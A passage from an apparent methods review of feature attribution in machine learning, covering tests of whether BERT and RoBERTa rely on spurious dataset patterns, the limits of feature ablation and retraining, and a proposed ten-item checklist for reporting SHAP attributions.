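3. The classifier labels examples that contain a pattern but whose correct label is not the one the pattern predicts. If it chooses the predicted label more often than it does without the pattern, the pattern goes on to the next step.
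4. GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern while preserving their meaning. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning.
5. The classifier scores both versions. Ravuru and Srivastava count the pattern as used if removing it lowers the probability of the associated label by a minimum amount and the drop is statistically significant.

Two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, were trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Ten patterns passed the statistical tests. BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa six, with the same results for three random seeds. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, multiplied the odds of its associated label by ten, but neither model used it. A strong correlation in the data therefore did not show that a model relied on it.

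For models that classify reviews as positive or negative, the procedure confirmed none of the 13 patterns it could test. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, because words that express an opinion are part of the task, not shortcuts. The models may still rely on such words. An edit that removes "wonderful" but keeps the review positive may well replace it with "excellent", and a model that relies on praise would respond to either.

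Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that removing a pattern can also change other properties of the text. They audited 100 accepted edits by hand and found that 94 had kept the correct label. When several patterns occur in the same example, GPT-4o removes them together, so the measured effect can exceed what any one of them contributes. In a test on toxic comments, BERT appeared to use all ten patterns when GPT-4o removed them together, but only nine when GPT-4o removed them individually. Ravuru and Srivastava also acknowledge that the procedure misses any shortcut that a short piece of code cannot express, such as a writing style.

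One could test TabAgent by rewriting the Next Action text in held-out decisions to call for a different step, then rescoring all the candidates. Unlike the field's SHAP value, this would show whether the field affects which tools reach the shortlist. The rewritten text would still have to fit the progress summary and the other fields.

### Removing inputs and retraining

Removing a feature and retraining avoids unrealistic rows, but it produces a new classifier, which may get the same information from a feature that the old one ignored.

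In the neoantigen study, removing the gene column and retraining lowered the average balanced accuracy of the twelve classifiers only from 0.719 to 0.714, although the gene had received most of the attribution in five of them. Removing the HLA allele as well lowered the average to 0.629, and every classifier did worse. Small changes in a single classifier are harder to interpret. The accuracy of linear discriminant analysis fell by 0.047 without the gene, but its standard deviation across folds was 0.100, so the averages alone do not show whether the loss was real.

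Levy and colleagues removed the features that came from the agent's runs, leaving only the raw text of the task and the candidate tool. They report that performance then "collapses" for classifiers ranging from decision trees to large pretrained models for tables. These classifiers had performed about equally well with the full set of features. This is good evidence that the agent's records contain information that helps predict its choice of tools, whichever kind of classifier is used.

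The ablation does not show which of those features the original CatBoost classifier used. Suppose Next Action and the progress summary contain the same information, and CatBoost uses only Next Action. Retraining without Next Action would not lower performance, because the new classifier could use the summary. Retraining without either could lower performance a lot, although the original classifier never used the summary. Poor performance on raw text alone is compatible with almost any ranking of TabAgent's prose fields, so it cannot confirm their SHAP ranking.

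### Settings that others need to repeat the check

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions. It is a proposal by two researchers, not an agreed standard. Applied to KernelSHAP on held-out folds, it asks for roughly the following:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model and output | The classifier, its training data, and whether the attributions divide its score or the log-odds |
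| Features | Whether a text field counts as one feature or many, and whether the results use signed or absolute values |
| Background | Which rows, how many, and how the analyst drew them |
| Value function | Marginal or conditional, with any limits on perturbed rows |
| Coalitions | How the program draws them, and how many it uses per explained row |
| Properties | Which of the Shapley properties hold for these settings |
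| Sampling error | Random seeds, and the variation between repeated runs |
| Sanity check | How the attributions change when the model's parameters or the training labels are random |
| Quality | One measure of how well the attributions match changes in the output, and one of their stability |
| Known weaknesses | Any that apply, such as correlated features |

The checklist includes a short, one-paragraph worked example of a credit-risk model explained with TreeSHAP. The example includes a warning that the correlation between income and debt-to-income ratio affects the attributions, but it omits the stability measure that the checklist requires. It also rules out sampling error because TreeSHAP is exact, although the background data is itself a sample of 1,000 rows.

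Cross-validation adds settings that the ten items don't mention by name. The report should state which rows the analyst kept together in a fold, whether each row's attributions came from a classifier that had not trained on that row, and how the analyst combined the folds. It should also give the ranking for each fold and the SHAP library's version and feature-selection setting.

The neoantigen study reports many of these details. It used version 0.49.1 of the library, 50 background rows and a limit of 150 model evaluations, which is ten times $2M+1$ for $M=7$ features. It also reports refitting each classifier on all 199 peptides before explaining it, so readers can tell that the attributions describe training rows.
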